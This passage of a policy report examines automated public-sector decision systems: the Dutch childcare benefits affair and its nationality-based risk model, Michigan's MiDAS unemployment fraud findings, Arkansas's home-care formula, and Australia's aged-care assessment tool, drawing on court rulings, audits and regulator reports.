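De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports a court case about a mother from whom Toeslagen reclaimed or withheld more than 200,000 euros over eight benefit years. Toeslagen was right about part of the sum. It also took money out of her housing and healthcare benefits. From 2017 until 2022, the state seized part of her wages, leaving her 1,359 euros a month from a gross salary of about 3,718. She told the court that she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the state did not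 dispute this.

### What the risk model scored

Toeslagen introduced its risk classification model in 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The agency's director told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the aim was to catch mistakes while parents were still receiving advances, so that they would not face large repayments later.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared every new application, and every change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. A scorecard gave points for each indicator, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. In principle these included every application above 0.8, and the next highest scores filled the remaining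 places.

Amnesty International describes the model as self-learning, able to change how it worked without a programmer's instructions. The regulator also called it self-learning, but the eight scorecards the regulator collected, dated from March 2016 to April 2019, suggest that staff retrained the model every few months and applied a fixed list of points between versions. If so, someone at the tax office could have read the list at any time.

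One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model did not consider which other nationality a person held, and it counted someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score by itself. On the May 2018 scorecard, the difference between having and not having it was nine points. The regulator's published extract omits the points for the other indicators, so readers can't tell how much those nine points mattered.

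Many foreigners are fully entitled to the benefit, including EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other people with a valid residence permit, but the model used neither registration nor residence permits. The regulator reasoned that an indicator combining nationality with residence status would have predicted entitlement better and depended less on nationality alone. It therefore found the model's nationality indicator unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. Toeslagen had already dropped that indicator in October 2018, because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

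### What the reviewing official knew

An official who opened one of the 100 files knew that the system had selected it but could not see which indicators had produced the score, so the review was uninformed. The tax office, which had designed the procedure, confirmed to the regulator in writing that the employee handling a case "does not know why the system selects" it.

The official could check the details without contacting the parent, phone her, ask for documents by letter or invite her to come in person to a counter. Payment of the new amount could stop during the check.

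The missing explanation probably made the check harder on parents. Suppose the model selects the care assistant because her daycare centre is 40 kilometres from her home. If the official could see that reason, he would only need to ask about the distance, and she would answer that the centre is next to the hospital where she works. But if he knows only that the file is suspect, he has reason to ask for the contract, the invoices and a year of bank statements, and will then find the missing 200 euros.

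One argument for hiding the indicators is that an official who saw "not Dutch" on the screen might have treated the parent with more suspicion. But hiding them also meant that the people who handled the files every day had no way to notice that nationality was raising the scores.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held that Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions, did not apply to the model because an employee assessed every application it selected. Three years later, the EU's Court of Justice adopted a broader test in the SCHUFA case. Even that test might not have covered the Dutch model, because the score determined who would be checked and an official still had to decide the claim.

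### Group investigations, a blacklist and a label

Toeslagen found many of the parents in the affair without using the model. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. That year the tax office set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to fight organised fraud. The team focused on childcare businesses, particularly agencies that place children with childminders.

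A case began with a tip, for instance from the police or the municipal health service, that a childminder's hours did not add up or that someone had logged in for several parents from one internet address. Staff summarised the records of the parents involved in a "quick scan", which from 2014 included a table of the parents' nationalities. Employees met every two weeks to choose the next step, relying mainly on experience because they had no fixed policy. The regulator read the minutes of these meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced the choices.

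In 2014 staff twice requested data on everyone of one nationality. In the first case the tax office had found false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 tax returns sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. It suspected that someone was exploiting the Ghanaians. Toeslagen then listed everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why Toeslagen had searched for thousands of people after a tip about so few.

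The second case began when two citizen numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. Toeslagen listed 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, classed 246 people as risky and decided to send them letters about a visit to a tax office counter.

The tax office also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), that recorded signs of possible fraud by more than 270,000 people. Employees across the organisation could consult it. Many people were listed without proof and without their knowledge, and a listing could count against them in other dealings with the tax office. The tax office shut it down in February 2020, after press reports.

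Parents whom Toeslagen accused of "intent or gross negligence" lost the right to a payment plan suited to their income and to help restructuring their debts. The care assistant might have managed to repay 9,600 euros over several years, but under this accusation she would have had to find the money quickly or lose part of her wages. Officials made the accusation without properly investigating what the parent had known or intended. According to Amnesty International, the tax office had to recover enough from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave staff a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was true.

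### How much the algorithm explains

Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling and thinks it reveals an assumption that people of some nationalities commit more fraud. It treats nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity, so the use of nationality as an indicator is enough for it to reach this conclusion. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnic origin. For the latter, it required proof that the tax office had meant to distinguish people by ethnicity or could have foreseen that it would.

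If the model sent officials 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2019, it sent about 7,200 in total. The government's compensation figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims, so the model would account for about one in six even if every application it selected had come from a different victim. The true share must be lower, because some of those applications were incorrect and others passed the check. The tax office also said that it did not use the model to choose its group investigations, though staff sometimes looked up scores to add to a tip.

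The model could not have selected the oldest debts either, because it scored new applications and changes to current awards. The mother in the court case, for example, was also in dispute with Toeslagen over 2007.

The algorithm can explain only a small part of the debts, and Amnesty International describes it as a small but important and underreported aspect of the scandal. It made foreign parents more likely to be checked, at a time when a check could cost a family a year's benefit.

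### Objections and appeals

Parents could object to a decision by Toeslagen, and the department would review it. In the group investigations, it left objections undecided long after the legal deadline while it kept collecting the money or withholding the benefit. Without a decision on their objection, parents had little they could appeal in court.

Parents who did get to court faced the same strict reading of the law. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld Toeslagen's reading for years, and lower courts mostly followed. This made the practice harder to challenge by other means, since ministers could say that the law left them no choice. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members had told the government that robodebts were unlawful.

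On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned its strict reading of the rules. It held that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to a proportionate benefit, and that Toeslagen could weigh a parent's circumstances before reclaiming money. Parliament had not amended the rules, so the court could have read them this way earlier. In a 2021 review of its case law, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. By then the press and parliament had been investigating the affair for years.

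When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens approved the automated awards in 2020, it treated the right to object and appeal as a sufficient safeguard, although that right had done very little to protect parents in the affair.

### From an internal memo to the cabinet's resignation

One of the earliest warnings came from inside Toeslagen. In 2014 the department stopped the benefits of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven because it suspected the agency of fraud. Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser, wrote in March 2017 that the department had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. She is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of compensation.

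The National Ombudsman examined the same case and concluded in August 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh towards 232 families. He recommended compensation, which Toeslagen did not pay until the end of 2019. Both the memo and the Ombudsman's findings were ignored corrections, as this report uses the term.

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing for the files. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they obtained, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten used it to question ministers. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax office, resigned in December 2019. A government-appointed advisory committee found that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and exceeded them.

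A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, on 17 December 2020. The committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that was already scheduled. Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next cabinet.

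A larger parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, examined several decades of Dutch fraud policy. It found that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

Testimony under oath can establish who received a warning and what they did with it. But these committees did not reassess individual claims, so they could not determine how many of the accused parents had made no mistake. Their members were also politicians investigating parliament, among other things. The 2020 committee's criticism of parliament makes its findings more credible in that respect.

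### The regulator's evidence and the fines

The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. That July the tax office told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Both statements were false. In April 2019 inspectors visited Toeslagen, the tax office's benefits department, and found a person listed in its system as both Dutch and Turkish. A year earlier the system had contained second nationalities for 1.4 million people. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax office had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

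Searches of the offices could not recover deleted records. In 2013, Toeslagen had ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality, but the employee responsible later deleted the queries, citing privacy law. One result survived in an employee's own files and emails. Toeslagen had also kept no documentation of how it trained the model before March 2016. The tax office said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm only the last two and a half years of that use.

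The regulator investigated the use of nationality data, so its report contains the best evidence about the model but very little about the strict reading of the law, which did more damage. This may be one reason why the algorithm is so prominent in accounts of the affair.

In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary recalled that he had accepted the report's conclusions and left any penalties to the regulator. The regulator fined the tax office 2.75 million euros in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another 3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. The finance ministry paid the fines and the money went back to the treasury, so parents did not benefit.

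The regulator later investigated RAM, another of the tax office's risk models, and similar systems. The government had concluded in 2025, based on a study by the accountancy firm KPMG, that RAM did not meet the privacy and security rules of its time. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) is a letter to the state secretary about the investigation.

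### Compensation by late 2026

About 69,500 parents applied for recognition as victims before the deadline at the end of 2023. The government pays each parent it recognises at least 30,000 euros. About 60 per cent have received the minimum, and the average payment is about 40,400 euros. By the end of 2025 these payments came to just over 1.7 billion euros. Dividing that total by the average gives the estimate of 42,000 victims. The total excludes further damages, debts that the state paid off for parents, payments to their children and the cost of running the operation.

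The government had completed nearly all of these assessments by the end of 2025, more than eight years after the Ombudsman's report. The remaining work is mostly claims from parents whose losses exceeded what they had received. The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government's progress report, describes a new online route for these claims, MijnHerstel, which opened last winter. Parents can instead tell their story to a foundation called SGH, whose staff work out the damage. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that an offer can take a month online and about three months at SGH, but four out of five parents choose SGH. About a thousand people had signed up there and heard nothing further.

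The government wants every parent who is entitled to more money to have an offer by the end of 2027. SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. At its current rate, it would complete about 4,500 cases in the remaining 15 months, rather than the roughly 10,000 it would complete at the higher rate. Palmen set up a task force to speed up the work.

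Some compensation may have gone to parents who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on internal documents and on seven people closely involved in the assessments, who said that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings and that this had delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not reclaiming the money.

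If NRC's figure is right, almost half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. The large number of parents on the minimum payment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a parent who wrongly lost 2,000 euros also qualifies for the 30,000-euro minimum. The state deliberately chose generous rules after years of demanding impossible proof. Stricter checks would have saved money but put some wronged parents through the same experience again.

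Children receive less compensation, a fixed sum of 2,000 to 10,000 euros depending on age. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for the actual damage to the three children of the mother with the 200,000-euro debts, because the state had given too little consideration to their interests. De Dagelijkse Standaard notes that the court called the family's situation exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

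According to recent estimates, child protection authorities removed nearly 5,000 children of affected families from their homes. A committee found in 2025 that the affair played a large part in many of these removals, because debt put families under severe stress. About 300 of the children have asked parliament to have their files reassessed. Researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to do this since 2022, but the government has not agreed, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. Only about 5 per cent of the removed children have returned home.

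### The call to stop profiling

On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, called on the government to stop data-driven profiling, which uses data about groups to decide which individuals to check. The foreword to the commission's *Principes voor profilering* gives the childcare benefits affair and the fraud checks on student grants as examples of the danger. Privacy First (2026), a campaign group, drew MPs' attention to the commission's advice before a debate later that month. The commission repeated its call in its final report.

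Stopping all profiling would go further than the data protection authority did in 2020, when it called algorithms and profiles a fact of modern society and urged organisations to reconsider which data they needed. Toeslagen cannot check 583,000 households by hand. Without profiles, it would have to choose households at random or follow up specific tips. Random checks treat everyone equally, but they find fewer errors than a model that predicts well and trouble more parents who have made no mistake. Tips also carry risks, as the search of Ghanaian applicants showed. A ban on profiling in 2013 would have protected foreign parents from the nationality indicator, but it would not have spared the care assistant a debt of 9,600 euros once someone had opened her file.

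Sandra Beckerman, a member of parliament, argued that the existing limits on profiling often give too little protection in practice. On 10 June, in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), she asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. A month later, the interior minister sent the commission's report to the Senate with a letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). The government postponed its substantive answer, telling the lower house that it would respond to the call together with the commission's final report.

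## Unemployment benefits in Michigan and home care in Arkansas: what lawsuits and audits established

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. From 2016, Arkansas used a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and some lost more than 40 per cent of their hours although their condition had not changed.

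Most of the evidence about these systems comes from lawsuits and, in Michigan, from audits and the state's review of its own old cases. Lawsuits can produce good evidence, because judges can order an agency to hand over its rules and records, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can question its officials under oath. But someone has to find a lawyer and sue, and the parties often settle before a court decides what happened.

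### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under pressure to recover money. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that it might have overlooked millions in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Bridge Magazine reported that the system cost $47 million and that the agency had laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, a year earlier.

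In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five claimants. MiDAS compared claims with employers' reports and could flag a claim if the wages differed or if there was a dispute about whether the worker had quit. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. If she didn't, the agency, under its rules, treated her silence as proof that she had knowingly misled it.

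Claimants who answered the form could also be found to have committed fraud. Some of its multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for some of the accused, told Bridge that one form asked people why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and that MiDAS automatically classed anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as a fraud. The software could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

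MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then generated the notices and the bill and, if nobody appealed, began collecting the money. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on fixed rules, called logic trees, which the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review each of the software's results. Even this plan would have discouraged examiners from overriding the software, because they would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants. The agency let MiDAS decide cases without an examiner, and its new questionnaire left out the old form's warning that not answering would lead to a fraud finding.

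### One claimant's debt

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received 362 dollars a week in benefits in the spring of 2014. The agency later concluded that she had also earned exactly 733.45 dollars every week from 5 April to 28 June. Identical wages in all 13 weeks suggest that the software had divided an employer's total for the quarter, about 9,535 dollars, by 13. The agency's critics called this income spreading. Australia used the same averaging in Robodebt, but over a year instead of a quarter.

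The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, or twice the overpayment if it was below 500 dollars. For Cole, that meant:

overpayment = 13 × 362 = 4,706

penalty = 4 × 4,706 = 18,824

debt = 4,706 + 18,824 = 23,530, before interest

If Cole had earned the whole $9,535 in the last five weeks of the quarter, the overpayment would have been at most 5 × $362, or $1,810, and the penalty $7,240. If she had failed to report those wages by mistake, it would not have been fraud, so she would have owed no penalty, only the $1,810, a thirteenth of the bill.

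No court decided which weeks Cole had worked. She said she never received a questionnaire or a notice. In 2017, during her bankruptcy, she admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency.

The case of Kevin Grifka, an electrician, shows the error more clearly. According to his lawsuit, he earned $9,407.13 before his layoff in February 2014 and nothing in the rest of the quarter, and MiDAS spread the money over all 13 weeks. He told Bridge that he took his pay stubs and layoff notice to an agency office three times, and that staff told him to fill out paperwork that someone "might" look at. The agency seized his federal tax refund of about $8,500 and returned it after he went to a lawyer.

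### Why people missed the notices

MiDAS searched claims as far back as 2007, so many of the people it accused had been back at work for years. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence got their questionnaires and notices in an online account, and a generic email told them to check it. They had little reason to log in once their benefits had ended.

Others had moved. One notice to Michelle Davison came back to the agency as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address in December. It sent a fraud finding there in January but never sent the questionnaire again. Davison said she learned of the accusation only when her tax refund went to the agency.

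People who did open their notices found two documents with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them. The other accused them of deceiving the agency but did not explain why the agency thought the deception was deliberate. They had 30 days to object. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

Many people therefore lost the normal right of appeal before they knew they needed it. Jason Doss, a car worker, told Bridge that he found out from a reduced paycheck in March 2015, and that agency staff could tell him only that he owed $84,000. In a second ruling in the *Cahoo* case, in 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded testimony from the head of the collections unit. She testified that her staff told callers who questioned a fraud finding to hang up and call customer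 service, and that she could not stop the collection herself.

Some of the accused had more warning than they first claimed. Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the case is named, admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and had not read the letters in her account. But objecting promptly did not guarantee protection. According to the facts alleged in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman appealed a $19,910 bill on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and cancelled the debt.

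People who reached a judge usually won. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld fraud findings in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). They also had to wait, as the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while no one appealed another 62,784. The 8 per cent figure therefore covers only a small minority of the people accused, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest.

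### Where the 93 per cent figure comes from

The often-quoted figure that MiDAS was wrong 93 per cent of the time comes from the agency's 2016 review with the US Department of Labor. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the reviewers examined 22,427 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). They rejected the fraud finding in 20,965 cases, or 93 per cent. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the rate applied to "auto-adjudicated" cases, those the software had decided.

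The remaining 31,000 or so cases had not been examined when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the result. Sander Levin, the member of Congress who had asked for the inquiry, called for a review of those cases too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed in January 2017 (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced the final results of its review in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The review covered all the cases that had ended in a fraud penalty without an appeal. These cases involved 49,910 people.

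| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the 40,195 computer decisions include all 22,427 cases from the first review, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest. The 93 per cent figure was accurate for the first review but too high for MiDAS as a whole. Across both groups in the full review, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70 per cent.

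In these reviews, an error is a fraud finding that the agency could not uphold, even if the person was not entitled to the money. The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not the fourfold penalty.

This explanation suited the agency, but its own figures cast some doubt on it. In May 2017, partway through the review, it published its reasons for reversing 6,872 cases that had involved staff. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the original finding in 72 per cent of these cases rested on wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that method, and the agency reversed such findings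 unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to do so, which left it unproven whether those claimants had been overpaid.

### How much the investigators helped

The agency reversed 44 per cent of the findings that involved an investigator and 85 per cent of those that did not. On these figures, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the comparison warrants caution.

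The agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case, perhaps those with better evidence of fraud. The count also includes only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out every case that an investigator dropped. Investigators may therefore have prevented more wrong accusations than the 44 per cent suggests.

The division between the two groups was also unclear. In May 2017 the agency said staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 cases, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Employees had probably handled some cases in the computer group as well. For example, employees opened both of Cole's fraud cases, but the software moved each from pending to closed within seconds.

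An error rate of 44 per cent is still very high for cases that someone had checked. The *Cahoo* ruling suggests why. Review was constrained because employees who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they also had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Davison's file shows employees' names beside every step but one, and she later won her appeal. Another 15 per cent of the reversals explained in May 2017 came after the agency contacted the claimant and got new information, which an investigator could have asked for at the start.

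### How the agency stopped the automatic findings

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Bridge that employees had warned him about the system in 2014 and were making no progress inside the agency. Gray wrote to the US Department of Labor about it in 2015.

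The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. It had been running for 22 months. In September the Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

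The state auditor published two reports the following year. The second, in April 2016, concluded that the agency needed to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The debts remained after Michigan stopped making the automated findings. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several of the accused had filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in 2015. In January 2017 a federal court ordered the state to suspend collection within 45 days. The parties settled on 2 February, and the next day the agency took another $196 from Jason Doss's pay.

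The settlement required the agency to review the old fraud findings. The agency also agreed to send accusations by post as well as email, to obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and to delay collection during appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) described these as practices the agency had already adopted. In *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, Hector quoted the plaintiffs' lawyer, David Blanchard, as saying the safeguards would give people notice and time to respond before anyone took their money. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

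The main systemic correction came after the full review, when the agency began refunding $20.8 million without requiring people to appeal. The refunds began two years after the switch-off and did not cover late fees or court costs, according to Democratic legislators quoted in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The agency's penalty and interest fund had earlier grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

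### Bauserman and the people it left out

Bauserman sued the agency in the state's Court of Claims on 9 September 2015, seeking damages for everyone in his position. For almost two years the state argued that he had sued too late, and the Court of Appeals agreed in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed in April 2019, holding that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took a person's money, not from the day of the fraud finding.

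That ruling saved Bauserman's claim but excluded a large group of people. The class action could include only those whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that March. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in *Cahoo*, first lost money in May 2014 and would have been too late, although she said she did not hear of the accusation until 2017.

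In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their rights under the state constitution, unless they have another adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test and saw no case for damages under it. The majority assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and sent the case back. It never went to trial, because the parties agreed on a $20 million settlement that October. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible.

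A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Bridge Michigan reported that the class had about 3,200 members, for an average payment of 6,250 dollars each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost. The state's own review had covered 49,910 people, so the class was about 6 per cent as large.

Winning an individual case could also be expensive. Robert Nevins, a city worker, won back 6,000 dollars before a judge in December 2016 and paid his lawyer 2,000. Nancy DeRocco went bankrupt, and the court ordered her to pay the agency just over 3,300 dollars. According to Bridge, she might not be able to recover that money.

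### What came out in court

The *Cahoo* suit, filed in 2017, failed against the agency's officials, but it produced most of the evidence about how MiDAS worked. For example, an agency witness who had reviewed Mendyk's file said that an examiner made the fraud findings against her. That account might have stood if a lawyer had not demanded the system's log, where the decisive steps were marked "batch," meaning that the software had taken them. The steps followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

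The same scrutiny weakened the plaintiffs' claim that MiDAS cut off benefits without warning. The evidence showed that the remaining plaintiffs had already received all their benefits when the agency accused them, and that it had issued notices months or years before it took any money. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the two remaining officials were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful. The opinion, published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The trial judge had also refused to let the plaintiffs represent a wider group, so only they could have received damages if they had won.

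Some technical causes remain uncertain. Government Technology reported that agency officials would neither confirm nor deny that MiDAS had received damaged data from the 30-year-old computer it replaced.

### MiDAS after the scandal

The agency kept MiDAS and had employees verify its fraud findings. Gray, the professor who had warned about the system, later became the agency's director. Under him, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic to pay a surge of claims faster. Auditors later estimated that the agency had paid $10.2 billion to people who were or might have been ineligible, and called for better human intervention, as Bridge Michigan reported in January 2023.

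Another audit found errors in claimants' favour. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had calculated penalties too low in about half of cases, possibly missing $840 million, because it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly.

In November 2022, the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system at a cost of $78 million. The agency's director said in January 2024 that the new system should be fully functional by 2025.

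### Arkansas: a formula in place of a nurse

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled and older people on low incomes with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, state nurses visited each person and used their own judgment to set their weekly hours of care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then introduced a formula. Nurses still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used some of the answers to assign each person to a group, which determined their hours.

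Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of care a week. After her 2016 assessment she got 32, although she needed as much help as before. Small differences in the assessment answers could move a person into another group and reduce their care by dozens of hours a month, though some people gained hours. People in Arkansas received no useful explanation that they could challenge. In Michigan the software often decided without anyone examining the case, whereas in Arkansas a nurse assessed people at home but had no authority to change a result, even one the nurse could see was too low.

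Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in federal and state court. Cross-examination and expert evidence exposed two errors in the software. It used a version of the formula that left out problems caused by diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Nurses and patients could hardly have found either error, because they saw only the answers and the final number of hours.

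Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients won a temporary order against the formula in state court in 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The plaintiffs were likely to succeed in arguing that the department had adopted the new rules unlawfully, because its public notice had not made clear that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, struck the formula down in May 2018, more than two years after its introduction. He also blocked the department's attempt to bring it back through an emergency rule.

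The state courts based their rulings on the missing notice, not on whether the formula measured people's needs accurately. The department could still adopt another standardised method if it announced it properly. In 2019 it began using a new assessment and a table of the time allowed for each care task.

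## Aged care in Australia: complaints and hearings about a system still in use

Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has decided how much the Australian government will pay for an older person's care at home. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, but cannot legally change the result. Nurses in Arkansas were in the same position. Most of the public evidence about the Australian system comes from complaints, review requests and parliamentary hearings during its first year, while the government was still adjusting it.

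### How the tool sets a person's funding

The software, the Integrated Assessment Tool, grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that a single assessment process replace two separate programmes (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Independent review of IAT trial data*, 2026). Assessors began using the tool in July 2024. Its results became binding in November 2025, when the government launched Support at Home, a programme that subsidises services such as cleaning, gardening and meal preparation.

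An assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. Officials told a Senate hearing that assessors did about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessment tool combines 11 established questionnaires about physical, cognitive and social needs. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and a second sets the person's priority in the queue. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the department says the funding algorithm follows fixed rules and is not artificial intelligence.

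Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. For example, an assessor might record that a man can cook for himself and add a note that his daughter, who does the shopping, is about to move away. The assessor can use the note when writing the support plan afterwards, but it cannot change the funding available for the plan.

Support at Home has eight funding levels, from 10,731 Australian dollars a year at level 1 to 78,106 at level 8. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, a mistake of one level can mean a difference of between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. At an assumed price of 100 dollars for an hour of help, that is:

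smallest difference: 5,300 / 100 = 53 hours a year, about one hour a week

largest difference: 20,000 / 100 = 200 hours a year, almost four hours a week

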